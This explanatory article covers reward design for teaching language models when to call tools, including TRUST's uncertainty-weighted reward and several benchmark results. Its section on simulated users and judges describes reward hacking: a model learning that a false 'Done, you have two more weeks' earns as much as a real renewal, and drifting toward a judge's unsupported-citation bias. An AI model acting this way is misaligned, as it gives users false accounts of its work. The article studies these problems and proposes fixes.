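*AdaTIR* (2026) scales its reward by the difficulty of the problem. It cut the average number of calls by 22.1% to 97.6%, with accuracy comparable to other methods. Its models were also more accurate than the baseline when the researchers allowed no calls, which suggests the models had become better at solving problems alone.

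Because these methods use fresh attempts, they can track a boundary that moves during training, which the fixed labels in preference pairs can't do. A method that needs less computation uses a reference solution to judge whether a call is needed. In *ARCHER* (2026), when the reference uses no calculator, an attempt without one earns the full tool reward of 1 and an attempt with one earns 0.8. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some extra calls when the reference uses tools. If the reference has four calls, the model can make up to six without a penalty, but if the reference has none, the model earns 1 for making no call and 0 for making any. However, a reference sets the same standard for every model, including those that can't do the calculation without a tool.

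### Which turn earned the reward

Most of these experiments use single questions. A conversation is harder to learn from because one score at the end covers many decisions. Suppose the library assistant correctly looks up the closing time, then needlessly searches the catalogue to explain the Dewey system, and the visitor leaves satisfied. The reward makes both calls more likely.

Over many conversations, training should stop favouring the needless search, but slowly. If the search changes the chance of a good outcome by 0.02, and conversations go well about half the time for other reasons, it takes roughly 1,250 conversations with the search and 1,250 without for the typical error in the estimated effect to shrink to 0.02. For a call that changes the chance by 0.30, about six of each are enough to shrink the error to 0.30.

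Scoring each turn separately can lower an agent's performance. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* reports that naively designed rewards for each turn lowered performance by up to 14 points in training on customer-service tasks with a simulated user. Scores for single turns also miss what a call contributes to later turns, which only a score for the whole conversation can include.

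Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in a method called TRUST. A large model reads each training conversation and picks at most two key turns. It labels each with the right move, which is to answer, call, ask or decline, and writes a target reply. To keep calls from dominating, its instructions include a running count of the labels and a request to prefer the rarer moves when several turns would be equally useful. The reward for a conversation is then

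R = (checklist score for the whole conversation) + (sum of R_UQ over the key turns).

The reward for a key turn is

R_UQ = R_format + R_answer + c × R_move.

R_format rewards following the required output format, and the method sets it to 0 when training on whole conversations. R_answer rewards agreement with the target reply. R_move is 3 for the right move, 2 for a near miss and 1 otherwise. Near misses include answering directly when the model should have called a tool, and asking a question when it should have declined.

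The coefficient c depends on the model's uncertainty, which Zhou and colleagues measure by perplexity. This is 1 if the model gave every token of its response a probability of 1, and higher if it was less sure. Then

c = σ( (average perplexity of wrong moves − average perplexity of right moves) / 0.1 ),

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If wrong moves average 1.35 and right ones 1.20, c is 0.82. If wrong moves average 1.10, so that the model is surer of its mistakes, c is 0.27.

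Zhou and colleagues added c because training on the right move alone made the model confidently wrong. They found that the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training, 70.2% after training without c, and 35.3% after training with it. They describe c as a force that pushes the two kinds of decision apart. It isn't clear from the formula how c does this, since it is the same for all attempts at a message and changes only how much the move counts relative to the rest of the reward.

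In the table, Qwen3-4B was trained only on single messages from the When2Call data, while Qwen3-8B was trained on whole conversations, either with the checklist score alone or with key turns added. The figures in all but the last two columns come from When2Call, the multiple-choice test in which no question calls for a direct answer.

| Model and reward | Right move (%) | Unsupported calls (%) | Answered when a call was right (%) | Berkeley, multi-turn score | ToolSandbox, several user turns |
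|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 69.4 | 41.5 | 17.1 | 52.0 | 38.2 |
| Reward without c | 72.5 | 5.7 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 19.0 |
| Reward with c | 80.8 | 17.8 | 5.1 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, checklist only | 43.8 | 75.4 | 9.3 | 22.5 | 51.9 |
| Checklist and key turns | 62.3 | 49.9 | 8.4 | 29.9 | 56.9 |

For the 4B model, training on single messages without c more than halved the multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard. Adding c brought the score almost back to its starting level. The key turns did help the 8B model in conversations. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of interactive tool use, most of its gain came from scenarios with missing information, where its score rose from 55.6 to 90.7.

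Training on more conversations isn't enough to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 700 single-turn or 700 multi-turn examples. The model's multi-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard was 22.7 before training, 20.2 after the single-turn examples and 15.9 after the multi-turn ones. The researchers suspect that the recorded conversations contained early choices that were labelled correct but led to trouble later.

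### Simulated users and judges as a source of reward

Training takes thousands of conversations, so a language model usually plays the user. It doesn't always stay in that role. When Liu and colleagues used Claude 4 as the user in a test, it sometimes replied like an assistant, so they had to add an instruction to respond as a user.

A flaw in a simulated user matters more in training than in testing because the model can learn to exploit it. If the simulated visitor supplies the book's title whether or not the assistant asks, asking earns no extra reward. If the visitor thanks the assistant for "Done, you have two more weeks" without checking the loan, a false claim earns as much reward as a real renewal.

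Many replies also have no answer that a program can check. For emotional support or advice on fibre supplements, the reward has to come from a judge model, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards whatever the judge consistently favours, however slightly. If a judge scores replies with citations 0.02 higher whether or not the citations support anything, the arithmetic is the same as for the easy question above, and the model drifts towards searching every time. A penalty per call could cancel this bias, but the developer would have to know the size of the bias.

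### Do penalties only trade one error for the other?

A penalty on calls reduces useful calls as well as needless ones if the model can't tell which questions need a call. Suppose half of the questions are like the easy one above and half are like the hard one. For a model that can't tell them apart, a call raises its chance of a right answer by 0.16 on average. With a penalty of 0.05, it always calls and gets 66 of 100 questions right with 100 calls. With a penalty of 0.20, it never calls and gets 50 right. A model that can tell them apart gets 65 right with 50 calls under either penalty.

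The results fall between these two cases. For Zeng and colleagues' 7B model, the balanced reward cut calls by 86% on grade-school problems but by only 49% on the 2024 competition, so the model mostly dropped the calls it needed least. The 3B model that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO came closer to simply trading accuracy for fewer calls, losing nearly 5 points on factual questions.

Only Zhou and colleagues measured both errors directly. Their reward without c didn't penalise calls as such, but it cut unsupported calls from 41.5% to 5.7%, with a much smaller rise in false direct answers, from 17.1% to 24.8%. With c, both errors fell below their starting levels, so training can reduce both, though this evidence comes from single messages.

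A penalty on tool calls gives a model a reason to search less but no reason to search more. Wang and colleagues looked for questions that a baseline got wrong and that their 7B models, trained with a penalty, got right by searching more. They found none among almost 49,000, though the baseline already searched several times per question, which left little room to search more. Some tasks need a reward that encourages calls instead. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains models for long searches in which they may have to try many wordings, and it adds a bonus for each call up to 30, but only if the answer earns some reward.

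Fixed reference answers can also discourage useful lookups. If the library's closing time is always eight o'clock during training, the model soon memorises it. Answering from memory then earns 1 and a lookup earns 0.95, so the penalty for tool calls trains the model to stop checking. The developer can prevent this by giving the simulated library different hours in each training conversation, so that only a lookup gives the right answer.
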